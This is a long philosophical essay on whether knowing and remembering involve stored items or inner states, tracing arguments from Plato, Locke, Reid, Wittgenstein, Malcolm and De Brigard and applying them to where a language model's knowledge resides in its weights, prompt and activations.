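# Stored Beliefs and Inner States: Literal Description or Picture, in Minds and in Language Models

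## What it means to say that a mind stores things or is in a state

In everyday talk, people describe knowledge and memory in two ways. They say that someone has a fact stored in memory, as if it were an item put away in a place. They also say that someone is in a state of knowing or believing something, as if this were a lasting inner condition that makes the person speak and act as they do. Engineers now describe language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, in both ways. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether either description is literally true.

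A woman has known her parents' telephone number for thirty years. Her phone dials it for her now, and she goes weeks without thinking of it. She knows the number throughout, even while she is mending a bicycle. If someone asked for it, she would give the right digits, and if someone showed her a misprinted copy, she would probably spot the mistake. She can do this because she once learned the number. Everyone can agree on this much. But it is very natural to add that the number must be somewhere in her when she isn't thinking of it. This addition relies on the storehouse picture, the idea that to know or remember things is to have them put away inside us and fetch them later. It is a picture in the sense that it guides how we think about knowing and remembering, and some of its implications may be true of them, but not all need to be.

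### Wax, birds and a storehouse

Several of the people who gave the best-known descriptions of the mind as a storehouse were uneasy about the idea. In *Theaetetus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC (Plato, 1921, translated by Harold Fowler), Socrates imagines a block of wax in the soul. In his account, we press perceptions and thoughts into the wax as we would press a seal with a ring, and we remember and know each one for as long as its imprint lasts.

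Socrates wants the wax to explain how anyone can hold a false opinion. It explains one sort of error, in which a man sees someone in the distance and matches the sight to the wrong imprint, but it fails for arithmetic. In the text at Perseus, an online library of classical works, Socrates points to people who add seven and five in their heads and get eleven. They are not looking at anything, so they cannot have matched a sight to the wrong imprint, yet they mistake twelve, which they have an imprint of, for eleven.

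Socrates then tries comparing the soul to an aviary. A man who has bought a cloak but is not wearing it, he says, possesses the cloak without having it. In the same way, the owner of an aviary possesses his pigeons all day but, in another sense, has none of them. He has "acquired power over them", in the translation at Perseus, because he can catch whichever he likes, hold it and let it go. The soul's aviary is empty in childhood, and we fill it by learning. We hunt once to acquire a bird, and can then hunt again at will to get that bird in hand. The comparison fits the telephone number very well, since the woman possesses it all afternoon and has it in hand when the nurse asks. It also seems to explain the arithmetic mistake, since a man who takes eleven to be twelve has reached for one bird and caught another.

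Socrates soon rejects the aviary as an explanation of error. If the man who errs has caught a piece of knowledge, then knowledge is what makes him wrong, which is absurd. Theaetetus suggests that there may be birds of ignorance flying among the others, but a man who catches one of those will take it for knowledge, and that mistake also needs explaining. A second aviary, stocked with knowledge of which birds are which, would raise the same question again. The aviary explains what knowledge a man has available, but not how he comes by the right piece. The distinction between possessing knowledge and having it in hand survives these objections because it does not depend on the aviary picture.

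Augustine, writing his *Confessions* around the year 400, described memory as having great halls full of images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* lists later comparisons, including rooms, palaces, purses, a bottle, a dictionary, a tape recorder and a junk box. The phrase that lasted in English comes from Locke, who called memory "as it were the Store-house of our Ideas" in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690). He reasoned that the mind needs a repository because it is too narrow to keep many ideas in view at once.

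In the same paragraph, Locke takes most of this back. He holds that ideas are nothing but actual perceptions and cease to exist when nobody is perceiving them, so there is nothing to lay up. To say that the mind lays up ideas "signifies no more but this", that it has a power to revive perceptions it once had, together with an added perception that it has had them before. When nobody is perceiving them, the ideas are "actually no where". But a few pages later in the same chapter, *Of Retention*, he again writes of "dormant pictures" and ideas "laid up in store". He even insists that none of the revived ideas are new, which is difficult to reconcile with their having ceased to exist.

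Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher who became Locke's sharpest critic on memory, had no quarrel with the storehouse as a manner of speaking. Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), remarked that the comparison is "to be found in all languages", and asked only that philosophers "draw aside the veil of imagery". What he attacked was the literal claim that Locke had put in its place. The arguments are in the third of those essays, which Jonathan Bennett has put into modern English as Reid (2006), in *Memory*:

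- Nothing that has ceased to exist can be revived. Locke himself held that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence. A power to revive perceptions can therefore only be a power to make new ones that resemble the old.
- To perceive that one has had an idea before, or one like it, a person must already remember the earlier idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* presents this as a charge of circularity: the account presupposes the memory it was meant to explain.
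- The description fits things that are not memory. Someone looks at a friend's portrait, shuts their eyes and can open them again whenever they like. They have a power to revive the perception, and nobody would call it remembering.

This objection rules out "revive" in its strict sense, and it seems to rule out the added perception too. The woman with the telephone number never needed the added perception, since she can give the digits without thinking of any earlier occasion. The objection still allows a much weaker claim, that a person who has learned a thing can do something now because she learned it then. Reid's own view is close to that. In *Of Memory*, the same essay in its original wording, he describes memory as "a kind of habit which is not always in exercise" but is ready when there is occasion for it. He used the word "memory" only for events that the person remembering had witnessed,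 and would have called the telephone number knowledge, but his remark about habit fits it just as well. He also thought it very likely that memory depends on some condition of the brain, but denied that finding the condition would explain how it helps.

### How a state differs from a store

Reid's last thought introduces the other description, the state picture, which is the idea that knowing, understanding or believing is an inner condition that produces the corresponding behaviour. A state is a condition of the whole rather than one of many things held in a store. A pond that freezes or a person who develops a fever changes condition without gaining a stored item.

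The telephone number suits the storehouse picture because it is short, she learned it in one go, and she could forget it without forgetting anything else. Knowing French suits the state picture better. A dictionary's entries can be counted, but it is not clear what one would count in knowing French, since someone who knows it can understand sentences that nobody has spoken before. Plato's wax partly fits both pictures. An imprint is a state of the wax, because it is a shape the wax has taken, but each imprint should also have its own place and edge. Socrates allows that this can fail, since imprints melt together in soft wax and lie on top of one another in a cramped soul.

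An argument against one picture is often not an argument against the other. Suppose that learning a number slightly changed a person's whole brain but changed no part of it much. That would be a problem for the storehouse picture but not for the state picture. The state picture requires a single condition that lasts even when the person isn't thinking about the number, and that produces the right answers. Ludwig Wittgenstein challenged this when he questioned whether understanding is an inner state at all.

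### The five marks of a store

Many things are literally stores, such as a card index of telephone numbers or a grain warehouse. These stores have five features, and it helps to ask what a mind or a network would have to be like to literally have each one.

- The items are separate. Each number has its own card, and one can count the cards. In a person, whatever underlies her knowing this number would have to be distinct from whatever underlies her knowing the others. If the same structure served for thousands of facts, and no part of it belonged to any one of them, this would be false.
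- The items stay there while nobody uses them. This asks for more than that the woman can still give the number on Wednesday. Her still being able to do so is retention. Storage requires in addition that something which carries the number lasts through the whole interval.
- Each item is somewhere. There has to be an answer to "where?" that is narrower than "in her" or "in her head".
- Using an item means going and getting it. The card is the same card before, during and after someone consults it. A person who works out seventeen times six afresh every time she needs it is not fetching 102 from anywhere. This mark also requires some means of finding the right item, and Plato's second aviary is a warning of what happens if the finder already has to know everything that is in the store.
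- One can remove a single item and leave the rest as they were. Burn one card and the other numbers are still in the drawer.

Robert Hooke, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher, believed nearly all of this literally about the brain. He took ideas in memory to be "material and bulky". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that no two ideas could occupy the same space, that each lay on its own stretch of the brain's coils, and that a separate mechanism extracted them when needed. The encyclopedia calls such views localist. It adds that someone today can believe in memory traces (whatever past experience leaves in the brain that makes later remembering possible) without thinking of them as "sacks of grain in a storehouse".

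Something can have some of the marks of storage and lack others. Sugar stirred into tea is still in the cup an hour later and has a rough location, but the second spoonful is no longer a separate item that anyone could point to or take out again. A yes or no to whether the sugar is stored in the tea would leave out most of what there is to know, so it is more sensible to report which marks hold.

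### Literal, false, or true when restated

A sentence such as "she has the number stored in her" may be literally true, false, or a figure of speech for something true, namely that she learned the number and can still give it.

Whether a word with a figurative origin now describes something literally depends on whether the implications that speakers rely on are true. Electricians say that a current flows through a wire. The word comes from water, and in the eighteenth century many people thought that electricity really was a fluid. Today the statement means that electric charge is moving along the wire, at a rate that an ammeter measures in amperes, and it is literally true. Charge does not spill from a cut wire as water spills from a cut pipe, but nobody who uses the word expects it to, so this difference does not make the statement any less literal. "Stored" has already become literal in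 the same way in computing, where a file is stored on a disk in as plain a sense as grain is stored in a barn.

The restated verdict is the easiest of the three to abuse. Reid's treatment of Locke shows that a restatement can keep the old metaphor, as "revive" does, or be so loose that opening one's eyes satisfies it. A subtler problem is that a restatement is weaker than the sentence it replaces. If "she has the number stored" means only that she learned the number and can still give it, it doesn't follow that there is a place to look for it or a thing to delete. People tend to defend the weak claim and then draw conclusions from the strong one. This can have serious consequences, as when a court has to rule on whether a model's weights contain the books in its training text.

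### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network trained to give probabilities for the next token in a text, where a token can be a whole word or part of one. The network is a very long calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), which describes the training procedure for readers without a technical background, puts the usual number of weights between ten billion and a trillion.

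The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. Given "The cat is on the", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the source text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions of steps. Developers then usually adjust the weights further by training the model on people's rankings of its answers, and after that they leave the weights fixed. In ordinary training, nobody enters individual facts into the weights.

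A user gives the finished model a text, called the prompt. The network turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer to produce probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The temporary numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They depend on the input, while the weights are the same for every input. Many chatbots also run inside software that can search the web, open documents or keep notes about a user, and this software typically copies what it finds into the prompt.

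A telephone number can be in any of these places. In a file of notes, it is stored in the full sense, with all five marks, as it would be in a paper address book. In the prompt, it is a string of characters at a known position, and a user can delete it. The activations are more like Locke's ideas, because they are nowhere once the processing is over and the software has cleared them.

The weights are the hard case. They are stored as numbers in a file on a disk, but it does not follow that the telephone number is stored too. If the telephone number appeared often enough in the training text, the model may give it correctly with no file to consult and nothing helpful in the prompt. We can then ask about the model between questions what we asked about the woman mending her bicycle. The one large practical difference is that engineers with access to the model's weights can read every one of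 them, change some and run the model again.

Researchers have to look inside a system, because correct answers alone don't show whether it looks them up or works them out. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that only looks up answers, using good replies that a large team had written in advance for anything a questioner might say. The storehouse picture is literally true of Blockhead, and Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that it would not be intelligent. They treat the idea that language models are Blockheads as a hypothesis to test and argue that it is wrong, because models can blend patterns from their training text into new text as well as reproduce long stretches of it. Even so, a big enough table would give the same answers as a system that worked them out, so telling the two apart takes experiments on the weights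 and activations.

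## Whether remembering requires something kept in the brain

The woman who knows her parents' telephone number has retained it for thirty years. If learning it left a lasting change in her brain, that change may carry the number, as the ink on a card does, or it may only help her produce it. Someone who fell off a wall as a child may have a knee that still aches in cold weather. The damage is a persisting cause of the ache, but nobody could learn from the knee which wall it was. A diary entry about the fall is persisting content, because anyone can read in it what happened. People who say that the brain stores memories rarely specify whether they mean a persisting cause or persisting content.

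### Wittgenstein's seeds

In late autumn 1947, Ludwig Wittgenstein dictated remarks questioning whether remembering requires anything to be kept. Klagge quotes them at length in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality* and points out that Wittgenstein later cut them out of the typescript and kept them in a box for future use, so they were more than a passing thought. They appeared after his death in *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* and in *Zettel*.

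Wittgenstein describes seeing a man he last saw years ago, recognising him and remembering his name. He asks why this remembering must have a cause in his own nervous system, and why anything must be "stored-up there in any form". He suggests that people's psychology could have a regularity that nothing regular in their physiology matches. He accepts that this may upset our concept of causality, and thinks that if it does, the change is overdue.

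Wittgenstein compares the case to plants whose seeds always grow into plants of the same kind, although nothing in a seed corresponds to the plant that grows from it. If one seed came from a poppy and another from a thistle, no examination would show which was which. We could predict the plants only if we knew where the seeds had come from. He sees no reason why our thoughts, and so our talking and writing, should not be like this. A law of nature might connect the first and last states of a system without covering the state in between. He thinks people resist this idea because they imagine that a mental cause with no physical link would commit them to a ghostly soul.

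Real seeds are not like the ones Wittgenstein describes, since a botanist can identify the plant from the seed's DNA. But Wittgenstein's argument requires only that the seeds he describes be conceivable, and they are. So the fact that people remember things does not by itself guarantee that their brains contain traces, and anyone who believes in traces needs some further reason. The example does not show that there are no traces, or even that their absence is likely, though Wittgenstein sometimes writes as if it were likely (no supposition seems to him "more natural").

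In a more useful example, Wittgenstein imagines a man who makes marks on paper while someone reads him a text he wants to remember. Later the man recites the text by following the marks with his eyes. The marks are not writing, and no rules connect them with the words. Yet he cannot recite the text without them, and if someone alters or destroys some of them, he gets stuck or becomes unreliable. Wittgenstein says that the text is not stored in these jottings, and asks why it should be stored in our nervous system. The jottings stay on the paper the whole time and help cause the recital, which depends on them in detail, but they do not contain the text, since nobody could work it out from them.

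### Two claims about traces

Readers often confuse two claims in Wittgenstein's remarks: that a trace is not the memory, and that there need be no trace at all. The example of the man with the jottings supports only the first, because he does need his jottings. The remark that "whatever the event does leave behind in the organism, it isn't the memory" also supports only the first, since it allows that the event may leave something behind. In the passage about the man he recognises, Wittgenstein goes further and questions whether the event must leave anything behind.

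Commentators disagree about how much Wittgenstein meant to deny. Sutton (2014), in *Remembering as Public Practice*, contrasts an extreme reading with a moderate one. On the extreme reading, Wittgenstein denies that people's mental lives depend on their physical condition in the way that most scientists assume. Sutton prefers the moderate reading, on which Wittgenstein is criticizing the idea of separate, unchanging records, each in its own place. Sutton concludes that, whether or not there are traces, "the trace is not the memory". McDonough (2004), in *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life*, reads the seed passage as a doctrine that order in thought emerges from chaos, but he questions the usual assumption that the "centre" Wittgenstein mentions is in the brain.

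Moyal-Sharrock (2009), in *Wittgenstein and the Memory Debate*, also defends a moderate reading. She cites a hypothetical case from Wittgenstein's lectures in which hearing *God Save the King* changes one area of a person's brain, and destroying that area would stop the person remembering the occasion. Wittgenstein says this would give us no reason to think the altered area represented *God Save the King* any better than *Rule Britannia*. Moyal-Sharrock concludes that remembering depends causally on the brain, including changes to its synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), but that these changes are not stored copies. She relies here on Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker, who argue that retaining an ability does not imply storing anything.

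But a page later she writes that no physiological connections link her trip to Cambodia to her many recollections of it. It is hard to see how this can be true if remembering depends on altered synapses, since the trip presumably altered some of hers. She needed only to claim that no such connection amounts to her remembering the trip.

A memory trace, or engram, is not the memory itself, and scientists who believe in traces accept this. The psychologist Daniel Schacter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the two because what a person recalls also depends on the cues and circumstances at the time. A further reason, from Wittgenstein, is that even if remembering showed us past scenes as clearly as a hallucination does, we could not tell from the scenes alone that they were past. Even a perfect picture in the brain would not be a memory unless the person took it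 as a picture of something that had happened.

### Malcolm's case against traces

Norman Malcolm, a student of Wittgenstein's, turned these remarks into a sustained argument in *Memory and Mind* (1977). De Brigard (2020), in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*, lists the three conditions a memory trace must meet on Malcolm's account. First, the experience must cause the trace, and the trace must cause the later remembering. Second, the trace must keep the content of the experience unchanged until the person remembers it. Third, the trace must share the structure of what the person remembers.

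The groove in a gramophone record meets all three. The performance caused it, it causes the sound that comes out, and its physical features match the music one to one, as *Review of Memory and Mind* (*Notes and Queries*, 1978) puts it in explaining the theory Malcolm rejects. Someone with the right instruments could work out the tune from the groove without playing the record.

It is much less clear what a trace of recognising someone would have to match. A person may show that they recognise an old friend by saying a name, smiling or crossing the street. Malcolm observes that a smile and a greeting show recognition in one setting and only friendliness in another. If so, nothing that shares the smile's structure could make the smile a case of remembering. De Brigard reports a more general objection, which he attributes to Heil's *Traces of Things Past* (1978), that experiences have no structure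 for a trace to preserve. Heil also argues that trace theories are philosophical theories rather than hypotheses about how memory functions.

Memory traces also raise the question of who reads them. A person who wants a particular memory has to find the right trace among many, whereas a gramophone needle follows whatever groove is under it. If some inner reader finds the trace, we have to explain how the reader knows what to look for, which is also the problem with Plato's second aviary. If the person chooses the right trace, they must already remember what it was supposed to help them remember. And if nothing checks the trace against the past, critics argue, we have no guarantee that remembering puts us in touch with the past at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia advises believers in traces to accept that there is no such guarantee. People do misremember, and they find out from photographs,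 letters and each other.

Malcolm's most general argument is that a trace would not help explain remembering even if there were one. According to *Review of Memory and Mind*, he holds that it is a brute fact that we remember. If we put a trace between an experience and a memory, he argues, we have to explain how the experience leads to the trace, or how the trace leads to the memory, or both. This argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, a fuse would not help explain how a match sets off a firework, because we would still have to explain how the match lights the fuse.

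### The painter who thought he was imagining

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher made the best-known case for traces in *Remembering* (1966), eleven years before Malcolm's book. In one of their examples, someone asks a painter for an imaginary rural landscape. When he has finished, his parents recognise the view from a house where the family lived many years earlier. The painter does not recall living there and believes he made the scene up. Martin and Deutscher hold that he painted it from memory, because the only reasonable explanation of the likeness is that he once saw the view.

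They conclude that a person remembers something they saw only if their account of it is due, at least in part, to having seen it. The condition also explains why some true accounts of the past are not memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who got lost in a shopping mall at four, completely forgot it, and later heard about it from their parents. This person can describe what happened but doesn't remember it.

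De Brigard points out that the argument is circular if it assumes that we remember an event only if experiencing it helped cause the recollection, since that is its conclusion. He instead treats it as an inference to the best explanation, in which we judge that the painter is remembering and a causal link best explains why. Some people may not share that judgement, but they still have to explain the likeness, and coincidence is a poor explanation.

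To conclude that remembering requires a trace, Martin and Deutscher need the further assumption that a cause cannot act across a gap in time. The painter saw the view many years before he painted it, so they argue that seeing it must have produced a state in him that lasted and later helped to produce the painting. They add that this state must be a "structural analogue" of what he saw, although not a perfect one.

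Malcolm accepts that remembering an event is causally linked to having experienced it, but he denies that this requires a continuous process in between. Suppose you tell someone that a boat capsized last week, and when they ask how you know, you say you saw it happen. That is a good causal explanation, and it would be very odd for them to ask whether you were certain that a process had been going on in you ever since. Malcolm infers that the ordinary concept of remembering does not imply any such process. He is probably right about the concept, but a process may still occur.

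### What a gap in the explanation leaves out

De Brigard answers Malcolm by looking at failures. If someone swallows cyanide and dies, the cyanide explains the death well enough. But suppose two people swallow it and only one dies. To explain the difference, we have to say what happened inside them afterwards. Perhaps the survivor had a lot of hydroxocobalamin, a form of vitamin B12, in her blood, and it bound the cyanide.

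He then changes Malcolm's example so that you and Mary watch the boat capsize together, but only you remember it. "Because I saw it" cannot explain the difference, since Mary saw it too. Perhaps she wasn't paying attention, was given an amnesia-inducing drug right afterwards, or has since suffered brain damage.

Some of these explanations count more against Malcolm than others. If Mary was not paying attention, the difference lies in the original experience, and he can say so without mentioning anything that lasted. The drug is much harder for him to explain. He could propose a law that people remember what they saw unless they take the drug in between, but that law would not explain why a chemical acting on the brain should affect memory if remembering did not depend on anything in the brain. The obvious explanation is that the drug interfered with something that would otherwise have lasted.

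De Brigard doubts that anyone can separate successful remembering from failed remembering, which is a problem for the possible reply that Malcolm was discussing only the successes. In his example, Al remembers that a boat capsized and that the tip of its bow was red, but not which way it rolled. Bea remembers the red tip but gets the direction wrong. Cory gets the direction right but remembers the tip as purple. All three memories have something missing or wrong, as do most people's memories of most past events.

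This is a good argument for a persisting cause but not for persisting content, and De Brigard does not claim otherwise. He discusses a worry, which he credits to the philosopher Sarah Robins, that the neural mechanisms supposed to carry a memory change all the time, so it is unclear how its content could stay the same. He calls the worry "spot on" and says it should make us reconsider whether traces must keep their content unchanged or share the structure of what we remember.

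### Rebuilding the past

Psychologists have their own reasons to doubt that the brain keeps finished records. In 1932, the English psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued that remembering reconstructs the past. He accepted talk of traces but saw no reason to regard them as "made complete, stored up somewhere, and then re-excited" later. He thought they depend on our interests and change with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a broad consensus among psychologists today that remembering is constructive. It adds that construction is not the same as error, because people construct their accurate memories too.

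Many people can remember the same scene both from where they stood at the time and from outside, with themselves in view. The outside view can be accurate about who was there and what each person did. But the people remembering never saw the scene from there, so it cannot be a copy of what they saw.

Wittgenstein suggested in the 1930s that we can compare memory with a storehouse only so far as it fulfils the same purpose. He added that the things stored might "constantly change their nature", in which case they could not be stored at all. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a thing can change while it is being stored. Bread dough left overnight changes a good deal, but the baker has still kept it. The dough is not exactly as it was, however, and we shouldn't expect a memory trace to preserve yesterday's experience unchanged either.

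The evidence that memories are reconstructed mostly concerns events, whereas a telephone number is a fact and has no gist to remember. Still, recalling the right digits every time doesn't show that the brain stored them as digits, because a reliable process can reconstruct the same number each time.

### Interfering with the brain

Experimenters can test for a persisting cause by changing the brain between learning and recall. De Brigard describes a 1963 study in which Flexner and colleagues trained mice and injected their brains with puromycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The drug impaired the mice's retention of what they had recently learned, but the comparison compounds did not. More recently, researchers have switched a learned fear response on and off in rodents by switching cells on and off in parts of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They did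 this with optogenetics, a technique for controlling nerve cells with light.

Interventions like these probably would not work if nothing in the brain had lasted, but they do not show that what lasted has content. In Wittgenstein's example of the man with the jottings, tearing off a corner of the paper would likewise impair his recital, even though the text was never on the paper. A learned fear is also quite different from remembering an event. Moyal-Sharrock holds that remembering requires some effort or attention, and that automatic responses are not memory at all.

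Brain scans come closer to finding the content of a memory. Recalling something seen reactivates visual areas of the brain, and recalling a sound reactivates auditory areas. Patients with damage to the visual areas can lose the visual details of past events while still remembering names. These findings count against Wittgenstein's supposition that nothing in the brain corresponds to what a person is thinking. But the reactivation happens during recall, and a store would have to persist when the person isn't remembering. The damaged areas may have been needed to rebuild the visual details rather than to store them.

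De Brigard proposes a more precise experiment. Researchers would find a brain area that is active while someone successfully learns a particular face, then later stimulate that area magnetically to try to control whether the person recognises the face. If this worked, it would show that the area is part of what causes the person to remember that face. He acknowledged in 2020 that neuroscientists were still far from identifying the mechanism behind the trace of any single event.

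To show that content persists in the brain, researchers would have to tell from the resting brain what the person would remember, without relying on the brain's history alone. Nobody could do the equivalent with Wittgenstein's seeds. The content need not look like a picture. Some philosophers suggest that traces represent things through their relations to one another, so the traces of two similar animals might be closer together, in some measurable respect, than either is to the trace of a conversation. A whole network could hold content of this kind without a separate record for each memory.

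On present evidence, the brain literally stores something when a person learns a telephone number, if "stores" means that learning the number leaves a lasting change that helps her give it later. The experiments with drugs and light don't establish the further claim that this change holds the number the way the card does.

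## Whether understanding and knowing are inner states

Even if learning her parents' telephone number left a lasting change in the woman's brain, her knowing the number may not be that change or any other inner condition. People who accept the state picture think that knowing is an inner condition, an idea that is most tempting for something like knowing French. Wittgenstein examined it through a much smaller accomplishment, a pupil's learning how a series of numbers continues.

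### A formula does not apply itself

In the posthumous *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a teacher who writes out the numbers from 0 to 9 for a pupil to copy. The pupil might write digits at random, or make a regular mistake such as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. If the lessons go well, he starts to continue the series by himself, through the tens and beyond, and we say that he has mastered the system. Wittgenstein says nobody can state a limit for how far the pupil has to get before we can say this.

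Wittgenstein imagines someone making the natural objection that writing numbers, however many, is only applying one's understanding, and that the understanding itself is "a state which is the source of the correct use". That phrase sums up the state picture. Wittgenstein suspects that people who say this are thinking of how a series follows from an algebraic formula. But people can apply one formula in more than one way. A child who thinks that n² means twice n may know the right formula by heart and still get the wrong numbers. If we give her a second formula for using the first, she can misapply that one too.

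Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, discusses Wittgenstein's best-known example of this, a pupil who has learned to add two. He does it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and sincerely believes that he is going on in the same way. Schroeder warns against concluding that rules never settle anything, just as the fact that your bicycle could always be stolen doesn't mean you can never ride it. But it does follow that people must at some point simply be able to use a formula, and that this skill cannot consist in having another formula in mind. So if understanding is a state, it isn't the state of having an inner instruction manual, because somebody would have to know how to follow the manual.

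### "Now I can go on"

Understanding sometimes arrives in a moment, and one might hope to catch it then. Wittgenstein imagines that A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B watches and tries to find the rule. Suddenly B says "Now I can go on!" The rule is that the nth number is n² + n − 1, so the sixth is 36 + 6 − 1, which is 41. *Philosophical Investigations* and Wittgenstein's *Brown Book*, a set of notes he dictated in the 1930s, describe several things that might have happened to B:

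- He was trying out formulas as A wrote. When A reached 19 he tried n² + n − 1, and the 29 confirmed it.
- He thought of no formula. He felt some tension, had various vague thoughts, and then looked at the differences between the numbers. They are 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the next must be 12.
- He said to himself, "He's squaring and always adding one more." (The numbers are 1 + 0, 4 + 1, 9 + 2, 16 + 3 and 25 + 4.)
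- He recognised the series, as most people would recognise 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.
- He said nothing and simply wrote the next number, perhaps with a feeling of "that's easy", like a slight, quick intake of breath.

B doesn't need any one of these, since in each case he manages without the others. Nor is any of them enough. Wittgenstein remarks that if a parrot uttered the formula, we would not say it could continue the series. B might work out the differences and not see what to do with them. People often feel that something is easy and then find they can't do it. Even someone who writes 41 may have guessed.

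Wittgenstein questions the tempting idea that the real understanding is a process hidden behind all of these. Even if he found something that happened in every case, he would still have to ask why *that* should be the understanding. He also asks how the process can have been hidden from B, whose reason for saying he understood was that he did. In the *Brown Book* he compares the search for such a process to the mistake of someone who learns that the word "chair" does not mean this particular chair, and so looks around the room for the object that it does mean.

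Wittgenstein suggests that when the formula occurs to B and he says he can go on, we can take him at his word because of the circumstances. B has learned algebra, and when he has hit on a formula in the past, he has usually been able to continue. Wittgenstein does not claim that "B can go on" is short for a description of B's schooling. He compares the case to asking a doctor whether a patient can walk. "His leg has healed" is a good answer in a fracture clinic, but it would not answer the question if the patient were a baby who had not learned to walk.

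This is a convincing argument that understanding is not a conscious event, but a much less convincing one that it is not an unconscious state. B's failure to notice a process is no evidence that his brain wasn't in some particular condition, and that condition might be the understanding because it enables him to go on.

### Comparing knowledge with pain

Wittgenstein also compares understanding a word with what people ordinarily call mental states, such as dejection, excitement and pain. There are at least three differences.

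- **Timing.** A toothache can start at two, be at its worst at four and be gone by six. A person can also say that she has understood a word since yesterday, but it would be odd for her to add "uninterruptedly". Wittgenstein asks when someone can play chess. Is it all the time, or only while making a move? And can they play the whole of chess during each move? It would be odd, he says, if being able to play chess took such a short time and a game so much longer.
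- **Interruption.** Someone in dreamless sleep feels no toothache, and an exciting film may take her mind off it for an hour. She doesn't stop knowing French in either case. Wittgenstein accepts that understanding can be interrupted, but asks us to think about when we would say so. A stroke might deprive someone of her French for a week, but a nap would not.
- **Checking.** A person with toothache can tell whether it is still there by attending to it, and she can go on attending to it for a full minute. Nobody can keep watch over their French like this. To check it, they have to say or understand something in French, and that tests only a few sentences.

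So knowing French isn't a state in the way a toothache is. But immunity to measles differs from a toothache in the same ways. It begins with a vaccination or an infection, lasts through sleep, and isn't something anyone can attend to. Yet an immune person's body is plainly in a different state from that of someone who isn't immune. The comparison with pain therefore shows that knowing French isn't a state of consciousness, but it could still be another kind of state.

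### A reservoir of acts

In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein goes further and describes a "general disease of thinking" that leads people to look for, and find, "a mental state from which all our acts spring as from a reservoir". His example is the statement that fashions change because people's taste changes, which suggests that taste is a mental state that produces the new clothes. He asks why a tailor's change of taste can't consist, partly or wholly, in designing a different cut of dress from last year's.

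Wittgenstein accepts the objection that a tailor might design something new without having changed his taste, perhaps because a customer insisted. But he denies that a real change of taste must therefore involve an extra inner ingredient. He thinks the form of our sentences misleads us. "Beer is alcoholic" is about an ingredient of beer, and we are inclined to hear "he has good taste" or "he understands" in the same way.

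The example shows how an explanation can be empty. If our only reason for saying that the tailor's taste changed is that he designs different dresses, the change can't explain the dresses. But the example doesn't show that every such explanation is empty, since an engineer can measure the water in a real reservoir without turning on a tap.

Wittgenstein expresses a very similar thought in section 149 of *Philosophical Investigations*. He says that people who call knowing the alphabet a state of mind are thinking of the state of an apparatus, perhaps the brain, which explains how they come to recite it. He calls such a state a disposition, although Gilbert Ryle and Anthony Kenny would both distinguish a disposition from the structure that underlies it. He objects that there would then have to be two ways to tell whether someone is in the state. One is to observe its effects, such as a child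 reciting the alphabet. The other would be to find out how the apparatus is built, separately from anything it does.

A doctor can check whether someone is immune to measles by waiting to see if they fall ill after exposure, or by testing their blood for antibodies. We can check whether someone knows the alphabet only by having them recite it. In the *Brown Book*, Wittgenstein remarks that people are sure a particular state of the brain must correspond to being able to multiply or to say a poem by heart, although they know next to nothing about such correspondences. He says they are really describing a "mind model", a hypothetical mechanism made up to explain what they observe. He adds that the same tendency makes us think of memory as a kind of storehouse.

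On this reading, section 149 allows for an inner state of knowing, but sets out what anyone who believes in one would need to find. Neuroscientists haven't found it for knowledge of the alphabet, but the argument doesn't show that they couldn't.

### States defined by what they do

Psychologists and computer scientists have a good reply to much of this. They use "state" in a theoretical sense and never meant anything like a toothache. For example, a machine that sells tickets for two coins gives nothing for the first coin and a ticket for the second. The same action has different results because the first coin changed the machine's state. An engineer defines that state entirely by what causes it and what the machine will do next. If the customer leaves after one coin, the machine may stay in that state all night. It still counts as a state in this sense, even though nobody can feel it and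 "uninterruptedly" would be a strange word to use.

Functionalists define a mental state, such as a belief or a pain, by what typically causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. In their terms, B's understanding is whatever state he entered by watching A that now leads him to write 41 and then 55. This also answers Wittgenstein's question about why something common to all the cases should count as the understanding, because its causes and effects would make it so.

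The reply succeeds against the comparison with pain. How people use the word "state" in everyday speech doesn't limit what it can mean in a theory, just as "current" can apply literally to a wire with no water in it. Facts about a state can also settle a question that behaviour leaves open. Suppose B says he can go on but writes nothing when A asks him to. Wittgenstein observes that we sometimes say B was wrong and sometimes say he could go on then but can't now. If we could inspect the relevant state, we might find out which was true.

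Schroeder argues that the functionalists still go too far. He thinks Wittgenstein could agree that perception affects mental states and that mental states show in behaviour. But he says functionalists move from noticing that people resemble a computing machine in this respect to claiming that people are such machines, a move supported by neither the analysis of our concepts nor any evidence. One of his arguments is that a man who wants strawberries and learns that there are some in the fridge may still not eat them. He might save them for later, offer them to a neighbour or remember an urgent phone call. This may not prove much, because functionalists expect a belief to have different effects when combined with different desires and other beliefs.

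His better argument is that two people can share a belief even though it has different effects in each of them. The same is true of understanding, as the number series shows. Suppose one learner uses the formula and another goes by the differences, and both are asked for the hundredth number. The first works out 100² + 100 − 1 and says 10,099. The second has to add her way through all the numbers in between, and may well make a mistake. Both understand the series, but the conditions that let them continue it have different effects, so by the functionalist's own standard those conditions are different states.

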